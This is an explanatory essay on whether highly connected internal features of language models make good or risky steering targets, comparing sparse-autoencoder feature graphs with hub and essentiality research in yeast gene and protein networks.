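# Whether highly central internal features are safe targets for steering model behaviour

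## Hubs, features and steering

Steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Particular directions in these activations, called features, represent recognisable patterns or concepts, such as a city, a famous person or a security hole in code. Developers can often change what the model writes by strengthening or weakening a feature.

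Features in a model act on one another, and some have many more connections than others. The same is true of the proteins and genes in a cell. Biologists call the most connected ones hubs and have long studied what happens when one fails or a drug blocks it. A highly connected feature might be the most efficient target for steering a model because it can affect so many other features, but steering it might also do the most unintended harm for the same reason.

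### Hubs in the cell

A network is a set of nodes, which stand for things, and edges, which join related things. In a protein-interaction network, each node is a protein, and an edge joins two proteins that experiments have found, or computations have predicted, to interact. A node's degree is the number of nodes it is joined to, and a hub is a node with a much higher degree than most. For example, a protein that binds forty partners is a hub if most others bind two or three. Degree is one measure of centrality, which is how important a node's position in the network is. A high degree does not by itself mean that the cell needs the protein.

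Such a graph leaves out a lot of biology. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* uses part of the MAPK/ERK pathway, a chain of molecules that relays signals inside the cell, as an example. A faithful model of the pathway contains several kinds of molecule and some relations among three or more molecules. To look for patterns across large numbers of proteins, researchers keep only one or two kinds of node and edge and break every group relation into pairs. These choices partly determine which proteins appear as hubs.

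A gene-regulatory network records which genes control which. Its edges run from a regulator, typically a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off), to a target gene. *From time-series transcriptomics to gene regulatory networks* explains that these edges have both a direction and a sign, which is positive for activation and negative for inhibition. An edge that represents binding has no direction, because if A binds B then B binds A, so a biologist cannot tell from that edge alone which of the two changes the other. In what *Bridging the gap between clinicians and systems biologists* calls association networks, an edge means only that two things share some property, such as two genes tending to be active together.

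In a network with directed edges, a gene can be a hub because it controls many others or because many regulators control it. *Design principles of molecular networks revealed by global comparisons and composite motifs* looked for hubs only among the regulators, because incoming edges are probably not concentrated on particular targets. *Evidence of Highly Regulated Genes (in-Hubs) in Gene Networks of Saccharomyces Cerevisiae* did find hubs among the targets in yeast when it also counted proteins that bind to transcription factors. Some genes then had 40 or more incoming edges, whereas none had more than 16 with transcription factors alone. Including these proteins makes biological sense because they can change gene activity through the factors they bind. When yeast uses the sugar galactose, for example, the proteins Gal3p and Gal80p modulate the transcription factor Gal4p.

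### The residual stream and its features

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that communicate through the residual stream. The stream is a running vector for each token, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The stream starts as a vector for the token itself, and each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Anything added to the stream, including a vector added from outside to steer the model, stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and every later layer can read it.

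A feature is a direction in this space. Models appear to hold many more features than the stream has dimensions, which is possible if the directions are almost at right angles to each other. This is the superposition hypothesis. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, moving along one direction also means moving slightly along others. For example, two directions about 84 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.1, so ten units along one add one unit along the other.

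A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find features. Its encoder turns a stream vector h into a long list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(h) is how strongly feature i is active, wᵢ and bᵢ are values the encoder learns, dᵢ is the feature's direction, b is a constant vector and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training rewards a close match between ĥ and h. It also penalises total activation, which keeps most fᵢ at zero on any given token.

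In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features may have missed as much as 35 per cent. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

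Single neurons can also serve as units, in place of SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that work on one token at a time) form as sparse a basis as SAE features do. Anyone drawing a network of features therefore has to decide first what counts as a node.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

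Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a 24-hour public demonstration in May 2024, in which the company steered Claude 3 Sonnet by turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge. The company had neither prompted the model to talk about the bridge nor retrained it. The bridge came up in replies to most questions, relevant or not. The demonstration was meant to show this behaviour, but in a tool for planning a household budget it would be a side effect, meaning any change other than the intended one.

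The standard form of steering is a single addition:

h' = h + αd

In this rule, h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token position, usually in the residual stream, and d is the direction of the chosen feature. The dose, α, sets how hard to push toward the concept, and a negative value pushes away from it. The remaining layers then process the result, h', as if the model had produced it.

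*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) takes d from an SAE's decoder. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another common method, which needs no SAE. It averages the activations over prompts that bring out a behaviour, averages them again over prompts that bring out its opposite, and uses the difference as d. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and takes little computation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines the goal strictly, as a minimal change that adds or subtracts a concept's influence while keeping the text coherent. By that standard, steering that also changes other behaviours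 is poor, even when it produces the intended change.

Clamping holds a feature's activation at a fixed value c, whatever the text. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer splits the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, sets the feature to some multiple of its highest activation in the training data, and puts the error back unchanged. Every term except the one for feature i cancels, so clamping comes to

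h' = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Clamping still adds a multiple of dᵢ, but the multiple now varies with the text. If c = 5, the clamp adds five units of dᵢ where the feature is inactive and subtracts three where its activation is already 8. Duan used plain addition to avoid such sign changes.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually to see what depends on it. Ablating an SAE feature means clamping it at zero, h' = h − fᵢ(h) dᵢ, which changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. Some researchers set the unit to its average value instead of zero, as Zhang and colleagues note. A stronger version removes everything along a direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives the formula h' = h − r(r · h), where r is a direction of length one. This also removes the contributions along r of other features that are not quite at right angles to it.

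### The case for central targets

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that a feature affects the output through the downstream features it connects to. They give the example of two features that respond to the word "green". One feeds mainly into features for hexadecimal colour codes, which are used in web pages. The other feeds into a wider range of features for naming colours in different languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers suppressed the colour-naming feature, the model answered that grass is red. Suppressing the colour-code feature didn't affect the model's answer about grass, but it did change the answer to a question about the hex value of green.

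Many of the behaviours developers want to control are much broader than naming a colour. To refuse dangerous requests, a model has to recognise many kinds of request in many phrasings and languages. A developer who steered with peripheral features might have to find dozens of narrow ones and choose a steering strength for each. If one well-connected feature feeds them all, steering that feature changes the whole behaviour at once, much as one transcription factor can switch on a set of genes. The intervention might also be smaller, because the feature's connections amplify it, and a smaller intervention disturbs the rest of the stream less.

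A hub is a good target for steering refusal only if most of what it affects downstream is related to refusal.

### The case against central targets

The opposing argument starts from biology and has four premises.

1. Central nodes matter more: removing one does more damage than removing a peripheral node.
2. Nodes that matter more cause more side effects when something perturbs them.
3. A model's features form a network with central nodes in the same sense.
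4. Steering resembles the perturbations that biologists have studied.

Therefore, steering central features causes more side effects than steering peripheral ones.

The argument works only if all four hold. If one fails, the conclusion might still be true, for instance because central features happen to overlap more with other directions, but the biology would no longer be a reason to believe it.

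Premise 2 is the easiest to accept without scrutiny. A car stops without its fuel pump, but the pump has only one job, so weakening it does not affect the radio. Tampering with a part has side effects only if the part has several jobs. Geneticists call this pleiotropy, which *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability of a single gene to affect multiple traits. Hubs may well be pleiotropic, since each extra edge could give them another job. But a hub's forty edges may also all serve one function, which would make the hub both vital and specific.

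Premise 3 depends on what counts as an edge between two features. To a first approximation, two proteins either bind or do not. In a transformer, every layer writes into a stream that all later layers read, and Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives a "virtual weight" between any two layers. Almost any feature therefore has at least a faint connection to almost any feature in a later layer, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off or weight the edges before identifying hubs. Goel and colleagues weight the connections by statistics on which features are active together, which mixes causal edges with associational ones. Influence also runs from earlier layers to later ones. In that respect a feature network looks more like gene regulation than protein binding, so findings about hubs in gene regulation may carry over better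 than findings about hubs in protein binding.

As for premise 4, deleting a gene removes its product entirely, and the nearest counterpart in a model is ablation. Many drugs only partly reduce a protein's activity, which is closer to steering with a small negative α. A positive α increases a feature's activation, often on text where the feature would otherwise be inactive. Too much of a unit can be harmful even if removing it is harmless, so removal experiments reveal little about the effects of addition, which need to be tested separately.

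The meaning of "more side effects" in the conclusion depends on the doses being compared. If a hub moves the target behaviour twice as far as a peripheral feature does at the same dose α, it will probably change more of everything else too, but a sensible developer would give it roughly half the dose. Side effects should therefore be compared when both features have moved the target behaviour by the same amount.

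## Centrality and the graph it is measured in

Degree is one measure of a node's centrality, and other measures can rank a different node highest in the same network. The ranking can also change if a researcher redefines what counts as an edge. A claim that a feature is central therefore means little without the measure used and the definition of an edge.

### Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality

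In a directed graph, a node's out-degree is the number of edges that leave it, and its in-degree is the number that enter it. Steering a feature changes what lies downstream of it, so out-degree is more relevant than in-degree for choosing a target.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over every pair of other nodes s and t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v.

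Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. The scores satisfy λxᵥ = Σ xᵤ, where the sum runs over the neighbours of v and λ is the only constant for which every score in a connected network is positive. In PageRank, a related measure that Google's founders devised to rank web pages, a node's score is the share of time a random walker spends there. The walker follows a random edge 85 per cent of the time and jumps to a random node otherwise.

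Suppose a graph has seven nodes, made up of a triangle A1-A2-A3, a triangle B1-B2-B3, and a node X with edges only to A1 and B1. Every path between the triangles passes through X, so X lies between 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of nodes. A1 lies between 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, each consisting of A2 or A3 and one of X, B1, B2 or B3.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector (highest = 1) | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
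| A1, B1 | 3 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.183 |
| X | 2 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.125 |
| A2, A3, B2, B3 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.127 |

X ranks first by betweenness and, narrowly, last by PageRank. Removing X disconnects nine pairs of nodes, compared with eight for A1, but A1 can act directly on three neighbours and X on only two.

These measures need some care in a transformer, where influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. The resulting graph has no loops, so eigenvector centrality can't give every feature a positive score. PageRank still works because of its random jumps, but it gives high scores to features that receive many edges, so finding influential features requires reversing the edges first. A feature in the first layer always has a betweenness of zero, however many later features it influences, because no path enters it.

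### Four kinds of edge between features

An SAE supplies features but no edges. Researchers add those themselves, in at least four ways.

In a co-activation graph, an edge joins features that tend to be active on the same tokens. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such graphs for short prompts in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They kept the five most active features at each token and joined two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. Two features can meet this threshold without either affecting the other. If both fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1. The researchers also tested whole clusters of joined features. When they ablated the China cluster in a prompt about China's capital,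 the model's top answer changed from Beijing to Madrid. This is good evidence that the cluster matters, but it doesn't test any single edge inside it.

To build a causal-effect graph, a researcher ablates one feature, runs the rest of the model and records which later features change. The edges are directed and include indirect effects. For example, if feature 1 drives feature 2, and feature 2 drives feature 3, ablating feature 1 changes both of the others, so feature 1 gets an edge to each.

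An attribution graph covers a single prompt and counts only direct effects. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, take their features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ dₛ,ₗ · Jₗ · eₜ

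Here aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt, dₛ,ₗ is the direction s writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction t reads along. The matrix Jₗ describes how a change written at layer l travels to the layer and token of t, and the sum runs over the layers in between. If s has activation 4 and w is 0.5, s adds 2 units to the input of t. To make these contributions add up exactly, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and normalisation rescales the stream vector before a block reads it.

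The activation term, aₛ, matters for finding hubs. If a researcher computes degree from scores that omit it, a barely active feature can look as well connected as a fully active one. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for these graphs, gives the formula without a separate aₛ.

A feature's betweenness can change with the rule for drawing edges, even when the model stays the same. In the three-feature chain, an attribution graph has edges from feature 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, so feature 2 lies on the only path from 1 to 3 and has the highest betweenness. The causal-effect graph of the same chain also has an edge directly from 1 to 3, so the shortest path skips feature 2 and its betweenness is zero.

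Some researchers leave prompts out altogether and compute edges from the weights, using the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues described. Ameisen and colleagues point out a serious problem with this, which they call interference: two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. A feature could be a hub in the graph of weights even though most of its edges never carry anything. When they listed the strongest raw weights of a feature that makes the model name a game, many led to features with no clear link to games. Their correction, like the weighting that Goel and colleagues use, brings in statistics on which features are active together:

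corrected weight(i → j) = V(i → j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

V is the raw weight and E is an average over many tokens. The correction reduces a raw weight of 0.8 to zero if the two features never fire together. After it was applied, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But many connections with tiny raw weights ended up with high corrected values, so co-activation can affect the corrected value more than the raw weight does.

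The last kind of edge represents similarity between feature directions, usually measured by their cosine. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, measured it in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data. At layer 5, the average absolute cosine between two features was 0.036, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions. A hub in this graph is a feature whose direction is similar to those of many others, and this may help predict the side effects of steering it. An edge here does not mean that either feature affects the other's activation.

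### Firing often and being central

A feature that is active on a large share of text looks like an obvious candidate for a hub. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied such features in Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" is another word for an SAE feature). They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To check whether dense features were an accident of SAE training, they removed the directions that these features span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features, which suggests that the original ones reflect something real in the model. Some dense features track how far the text is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others, in the last layer, promote tokens that begin with a particular letter.

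Whether a dense feature counts as a hub depends heavily on how the researcher draws a co-activation graph. If an edge means that two features have ever fired on the same token, dense features will have the most edges. Kendiukhov's graphs of Geneformer use pointwise mutual information instead, which compares how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

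If feature i fires on every token, then P(i) = 1 and P(i, j) = P(j), so its PMI with every other feature is log₂ 1 = 0 and it has no edges. Deng and colleagues also deleted every feature that fires on more than 1 per cent of tokens, because such features are hard to interpret. That makes sense for finding clusters about China or Nigeria, but the resulting graph cannot show whether the most general features are central.

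Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a line. The two features in a pair are about as close as features can be in a graph based on absolute cosine, but they may have no edge in a co-activation graph, since a token can lie toward only one end of the line.

Many dense features align with what Sun and colleagues call the nullspace. This is the set of directions that the model's final matrix, which turns the stream vector into a score for each possible next token, barely responds to. Features aligned with these directions make up less than 1 per cent of the SAE at layer 25 but 40 per cent of its dense features. Sun and colleagues ablated them one at a time and measured the change in entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some had a negligible effect, despite firing so often, while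 feature 14325 had a far larger effect than the rest.

A direction that adds little to the token scores directly through the final matrix can still affect them through normalisation, which divides the stream vector by its size. A larger component in that direction makes the other components smaller after the division, which brings the token scores closer together. Ablating feature 14325 and its opposite partner made the model's predictions more concentrated, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers froze normalisation.

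Attribution graphs freeze normalisation too, so they would miss much of what feature 14325 does. The feature would look marginal in such a graph, even though an ablation experiment that recorded its effect on every token score would show it to be highly influential. Attribution graphs also don't explain where a model attends. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", their graph showed almost no influence from the word "National" on the answer. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

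### Exhaustive tracing in Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, drew a causal-effect graph for every sufficiently active feature in one layer of the transformer Geneformer. The model's tokens stand for genes, and its input is a list of the genes active in a single cell. Although Geneformer is not a language model, it has a residual stream and 18 layers, and Kendiukhov trained SAEs on it much as others have on language models.

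The experiment covered all 4,065 features at layer 5 that fired on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens. For each feature, Kendiukhov set the activation to zero in 20 cells, ran the rest of the model and compared features at layers 6, 11 and 17 with their values in an unmodified run. An edge required a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of more than 0.5 in either direction and a consistency score above 0.7.

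The resulting graph had 1,393,850 edges. Features had a mean of 343 edges and a median of 284, and eight features had none. The top hub, a feature associated with reducing gene activity, had 2,138. Only 72 features, or 1.8 per cent, had more than 1,000. About half of the edges led to layer 6 and 18 per cent to layer 17, so the effects faded with distance.

Kendiukhov describes this distribution as heavy-tailed and suggests that the model may be fragile if someone disturbs its roughly 70 hubs. The concentration looks fairly mild in the published counts. The 20 largest hubs have 32,044 edges in total, and the other 52 features with more than 1,000 edges have at most 1,327 each, so all 72 have only 6 to 7 per cent of the edges. The largest hub has about seven and a half times as many edges as the median feature. It reaches about 16 per cent of the live features in the three layers measured,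 whereas an average feature reaches 2.5 per cent.

Kendiukhov also calls the hubs bottlenecks through which information must flow, but this graph cannot support that claim, which is about betweenness. All the edges start at layer 5, so no path passes through a layer-5 feature, and every node has a betweenness of zero. A feature with 2,000 outgoing edges could be a bottleneck, or other features could carry the same information around it.

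Edge counts for single features also say little about what happens when someone ablates several features at once. The study tested eight triplets of features related by biological function, in 200 cells, and computed

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

R is the effect of ablating all three features together divided by the sum of their separate effects, so it would be 1 if the separate effects added up. The average for triplets with a shared function was 0.59, and the equivalent ratio for pairs was 0.74. At these ratios, if each feature alone moved a target by one unit, two together would move it by about 1.5 units and three by about 1.8. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94 per cent of 5,000 measurements and larger in seven.

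Overlap along a chain of features fits these subadditive effects better than spare copies would. Each triplet contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and if the earliest drives the later ones, ablating it already removes part of their effect. Kendiukhov interprets the subadditivity as redundancy, but that word can mislead because if one feature were a spare copy of another, removing either would do little and removing both would do a lot, so the joint effect would be larger than the sum. The one triplet that mixed two functions had a ratio of 0.56, so the overlap may not be specific to features that share a function.

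The tracing also used only twenty cells per feature, which makes weak effects hard to detect, and all of the cells came from K562, a human leukaemia cell line. The study did steer 14 features whose activity tracks how mature a cell is, but only two were from layer 5, and neither was among the top 20 hubs. It shows that causal hubs exist in one layer of one transformer, but not how steering them affects the model.

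Co-activation graphs take less compute than ablation, but their reported overlap with ablation results does not show that they can replace it. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an earlier and smaller tracing study, reported that 91 to 95 per cent of the features affected by ablation also had edges in the co-activation graph, and took this as evidence for both methods. But the graph had edges to almost every feature. Between layers 5 and 11, for example, it had edges to 4,369 of the 4,598 live features, or 95 per cent, so a random set of targets would have overlapped with it just as much.

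### Study bias and label bias

Study bias can make a protein look like a hub in a protein network. To find a protein's partners, biologists often use it as bait and record which other proteins bind to it. They choose some baits much more often than others, especially proteins linked to cancer, and each additional test is another chance to record a partner. Ablating every feature in turn avoids this bias.

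*Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* (Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues, 2024) combined 41,862 studies of human proteins and found a correlation of 0.57 between how often a protein had served as bait and its degree. The correlation alone proves little, since biologists may test some proteins more often because they really have many partners. The researchers therefore simulated an extreme case in which no proteins interact and each test has a one in 1,700 chance of a false positive. With 16,777 proteins to test against, a bait picks up about ten false partners per experiment, so a protein tested 50 times ends up with nearly 500. Using the real record of how often each protein had served as bait, the simulation produced a network with a few large hubs and many poorly connected proteins, much like the published networks.

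Some hubs may still be real. When the researchers counted partners in three ways that reduce the bias, the list of hubs changed, and cancer proteins were no longer prominent. One correction put chaperones near the top. These proteins help many others to fold, so they plausibly have many partners. But the three corrections gave different lists, and the researchers could not show that any of them removes the bias completely.

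Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015), in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*, tested the common claim that cancer proteins have unusually many partners. The initial difference between cancer proteins and other proteins was very clear. When they compared cancer proteins with proteins that had been used as bait equally often, the gap in average degree narrowed and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the gap in median degree remained significant. Study bias seems to explain much of the original difference, but perhaps not all of it.

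Choosing features by their labels can also bias a feature graph. Kendiukhov's smaller tracing study ablated only 30 features in each of four layers, all chosen because they matched known biology. Unlabelled features were not ablated, so they could not appear as source hubs in that graph. This label bias leaves unpopular nodes out, rather than giving popular nodes too many edges as study bias does.

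The exhaustive study found that 8 of the top 20 hubs had no biological label. A random 20 would include about nine unlabelled features, because 46 per cent of all the traced features had no label, though Kendiukhov presents the result as striking. Labelled features were about as well connected as features overall. In the smaller study, the 30 labelled features from layer 5 averaged 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17, compared with 171 and 63 for all 4,065 features. Picking features by label would miss many hubs because many features have no label, whether or not they are hubs.

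Labels are no more reliable in language models, where another model usually writes them from examples of text that activates the feature. Deng and colleagues found that none of the clusters from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and some clusters for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland. A developer who searched the labels for a central feature could easily miss it or pick the wrong one.

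Ablating every feature the same number of times removes both of these biases, but the results still depend on the input. When Kendiukhov replaced the leukaemia cells with immune, kidney and lung cells and kept the same SAEs, the average number of edges per feature from layer 0 to layer 5 fell from 236 to 75. Similarly, tracing a language model's features on news articles could make the features for computer code look peripheral.

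## Whether hubs are essential in gene and protein networks

Most of the evidence that removing a hub does unusual damage comes from baker's yeast. Biologists have deleted nearly all of its genes, one at a time, and recorded which deletions kill the cell. Roughly a fifth of the genes are essential in this sense when food is plentiful, and others may become essential in harsher conditions.

### The centrality-lethality rule

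In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (2001), Jeong, Mason and colleagues compared gene-deletion results with a network of 1,870 yeast proteins and 2,240 physical interactions. Most of the interactions came from two-hybrid screens, in which two proteins switch on a marker gene if they bind to each other. About 93 per cent of the proteins had five or fewer partners, and about 21 per cent of these were essential. Among proteins with more than 15 partners, about 62 per cent were essential. Biologists now call this pattern the centrality-lethality rule.

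The 62 per cent figure comes from only about a dozen proteins, the 0.7 per cent with more than 15 partners, of which seven or eight were essential. Jeong and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.75, but this is between degree and the share of essential proteins at each degree, and such averaging hides most of the variation between individual proteins.

Other data mostly support the rule. In fission yeast, a distant relative of baker's yeast, *Linkers of Cell Polarity and Cell Cycle Regulation in the Fission Yeast* found that degree was better than other network measures at predicting which deletions were lethal. *Gene networks from DNA microarray data* connected 5,293 yeast genes by their activity instead of by binding. Of these genes, 18 per cent were essential, compared with all six of the most connected. *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*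 (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008) confirmed the rule in six yeast networks, although it was weak in the one built entirely from a two-hybrid screen.

The method used to find interactions may also create some of the correlation. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, mention a proposal that the rule appears in two-hybrid data because biologists had looked harder for the partners of essential proteins. Pull-down experiments extract a bait protein from the cell along with whatever is bound to it. *Influence of Protein Abundance on High-Throughput Protein-Protein Interaction Detection* found that abundant proteins have higher degrees in pull-down networks but not in two-hybrid ones. If essential proteins also tend to be more abundant, abundance could explain part of the rule.

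### Rival explanations

Jeong and colleagues thought hubs were essential because they hold the network together. In their simulation, deleting the best-connected proteins quickly lengthened the paths between the remaining ones, while deleting random proteins had little effect. If this explanation is right, essential hubs should do more to hold the network together than non-essential hubs, and betweenness should predict essentiality better than degree.

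Zotenko and colleagues tested both predictions, and both failed. When they removed every essential protein from one network, 51.9 per cent of the nodes stayed in the largest connected piece. Removing the same number of non-essential proteins with similar degrees left 50.4 per cent, so it broke up the network slightly more. Betweenness did correlate with essentiality, at 0.10 to 0.21, but proteins with high betweenness also tend to have high degree. Once they controlled for degree, the correlation was no longer significant in any of the six networks.

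He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed that hubs simply have more chances to take part in an interaction that the cell can't live without. The yeast proteins Spt16 and Pob3, for example, bind to each other and help to copy DNA. The cell needs the pair, so deleting either protein kills it. If essential interactions occur at random across the network, the probability that a protein with k partners is essential is

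P(k) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ (1 − β)

α is the share of interactions that are essential, and β is the probability that a protein is essential for some other reason. To estimate α, He and Zhang found that 807 of the network's 7,356 interactions were between two essential proteins. They rewired the network at random 10,000 times, keeping each protein's degree the same, and found an average of 593 such interactions. The excess of 214 is 2.9 per cent of all interactions.

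They estimated β at 12.6 per cent. With these values, a protein with one partner has a 15 per cent chance of being essential, and a protein with ten has a 35 per cent chance. The predictions matched the data well up to ten partners, but too few proteins had more than ten for a good test. The formula also predicts that 12.6 per cent of proteins with no partners are essential, and 11.9 per cent of the 1,952 yeast proteins with no recorded interactions were.

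The weak point in He and Zhang's model is its assumption that essential interactions occur at random. If they did, knowing that one protein is essential would not help predict whether a protein it doesn't interact with is also essential. Zotenko and colleagues tested this on 1,849 pairs of non-interacting proteins that shared at least three partners. In 1,135 of the pairs, both proteins were essential or both were non-essential, compared with about 945 expected under the model. Some interactions may still be essential, but essential proteins cluster together more than the model predicts.

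Zotenko and colleagues argue that these clusters explain the rule. Complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together and work as a unit, do many of a cell's vital jobs. A protein in a large complex has many partners, and if the cell needs the complex, it often needs the protein too. The researchers searched for densely connected groups of proteins with a shared function and selected those with many essential members. One group, which helps build ribosomes (which make the cell's proteins), had 100 members, 84 of them essential. When roughly the top fifth of proteins by degree are counted as hubs, 76 to 85 per cent of the hubs inside the selected groups were essential, depending on the network, compared with 13 to 35 per cent of those outside.

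Some of this gap is automatic, because the researchers selected the groups for their essential proteins. To measure how much, they repeated the whole procedure with essentiality shuffled among proteins of similar degree. In one network, the gap was 54 percentage points with the real data and 24 points with the shuffled data, so a little over half of it reflects how essential proteins cluster in yeast. In the dense groups that the researchers did not select, 6 to 12 per cent of proteins were essential, a lower share than in the shuffled data. A protein can therefore have many partners in a dense group that the cell can do without.

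Song and Singh reached a similar conclusion by counting two kinds of partner separately. In a network of direct contacts, the number of partners in the same biological process correlated with essentiality at 0.25, while the number in other processes had zero correlation. The gap was smaller in their other two networks, where the correlations were 0.35 for partners in the same process and about 0.2 for those in other processes.

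Membership of an essential complex only partly explains the link between hubs and essentiality. Song and Singh found that, within such a complex, the essential proteins had more interactions on average than the non-essential ones. Essential complexes also tended to interact with more of the cell's other complexes than non-essential complexes.

All of this evidence is about physical binding. *The Importance of Bottlenecks in Protein Networks* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports that betweenness matters more in gene regulation. The study classified yeast proteins by whether they were hubs, bottlenecks (proteins with high betweenness), both or neither. In the protein-interaction network, hubs were much more likely than other proteins to be essential, even if they were not bottlenecks. In the regulatory network, bottlenecks tended to be essential even if they had few connections, but hubs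 that were not bottlenecks did not tend to be essential.

Yu and colleagues classify the transcription factor Swi1p as essential, though it regulates only 23 genes. Four other transcription factors control it, and it controls four more, so about 10,000 shortest paths run through it. They suggest that removing a bottleneck from a regulatory network cuts many regulators off from their targets, whereas protein binding has no direction, so there is no flow for a bottleneck to block. *Human Cancer Protein-Protein Interaction Network* likewise found that hubs matter more than bottlenecks in human protein binding. A language model's feature network is directed, like gene regulation, so betweenness may matter more than degree there too.

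### Hubs outside essential complexes

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a hub that belongs to no essential complex.

| Why hubs are essential | What should happen if someone removes such a hub |
|---|---|
| They hold the network together | Severe damage, since the hub connects as much of the network as any other hub does |
| They have more chances of an essential interaction | A risk of death that grows with every partner, from 35 per cent at ten partners to 52 per cent at twenty |
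| They belong to essential complexes | About the same risk as for an average protein |
| They are bottlenecks (in gene regulation) | Damage that depends on how many paths run through the hub, whatever its degree |

The 13 to 35 per cent that Zotenko and colleagues found is close to the average for all yeast proteins, as the explanation based on complexes predicts. The range does not rule out He and Zhang's formula, which gives 29 per cent for a protein with seven partners, the minimum for a hub in one of the six networks. But the formula also predicts that risk rises steadily with degree. Outside the essential groups, degree is a poor guide to whether the cell can survive without a protein. Its correlation with essentiality there was at most 0.17, and slightly negative in the two-hybrid network.

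### Buffering by duplicate genes

Some genes do a vital job but are not essential, because a second gene can do the same job. Genes sometimes duplicate during evolution, and while the two copies remain similar, each can compensate for the loss of the other, which biologists call buffering. A screen that deletes one gene at a time will record both copies as non-essential, however many interaction partners they have.

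*Joint Centrality Distinguishes Optimal Leaders in Noisy Networks* (2014) describes synthetic lethality, in which an organism survives losing either of two genes but dies if it loses both. The two genes can be duplicates, or unrelated genes in two pathways that back each other up. The paper calculates a joint centrality for every pair among 5,808 yeast genes and compares the known lethal pairs with the rest. According to the paper, biologists have probably tested high-degree genes more often, so the known pairs may not be typical.

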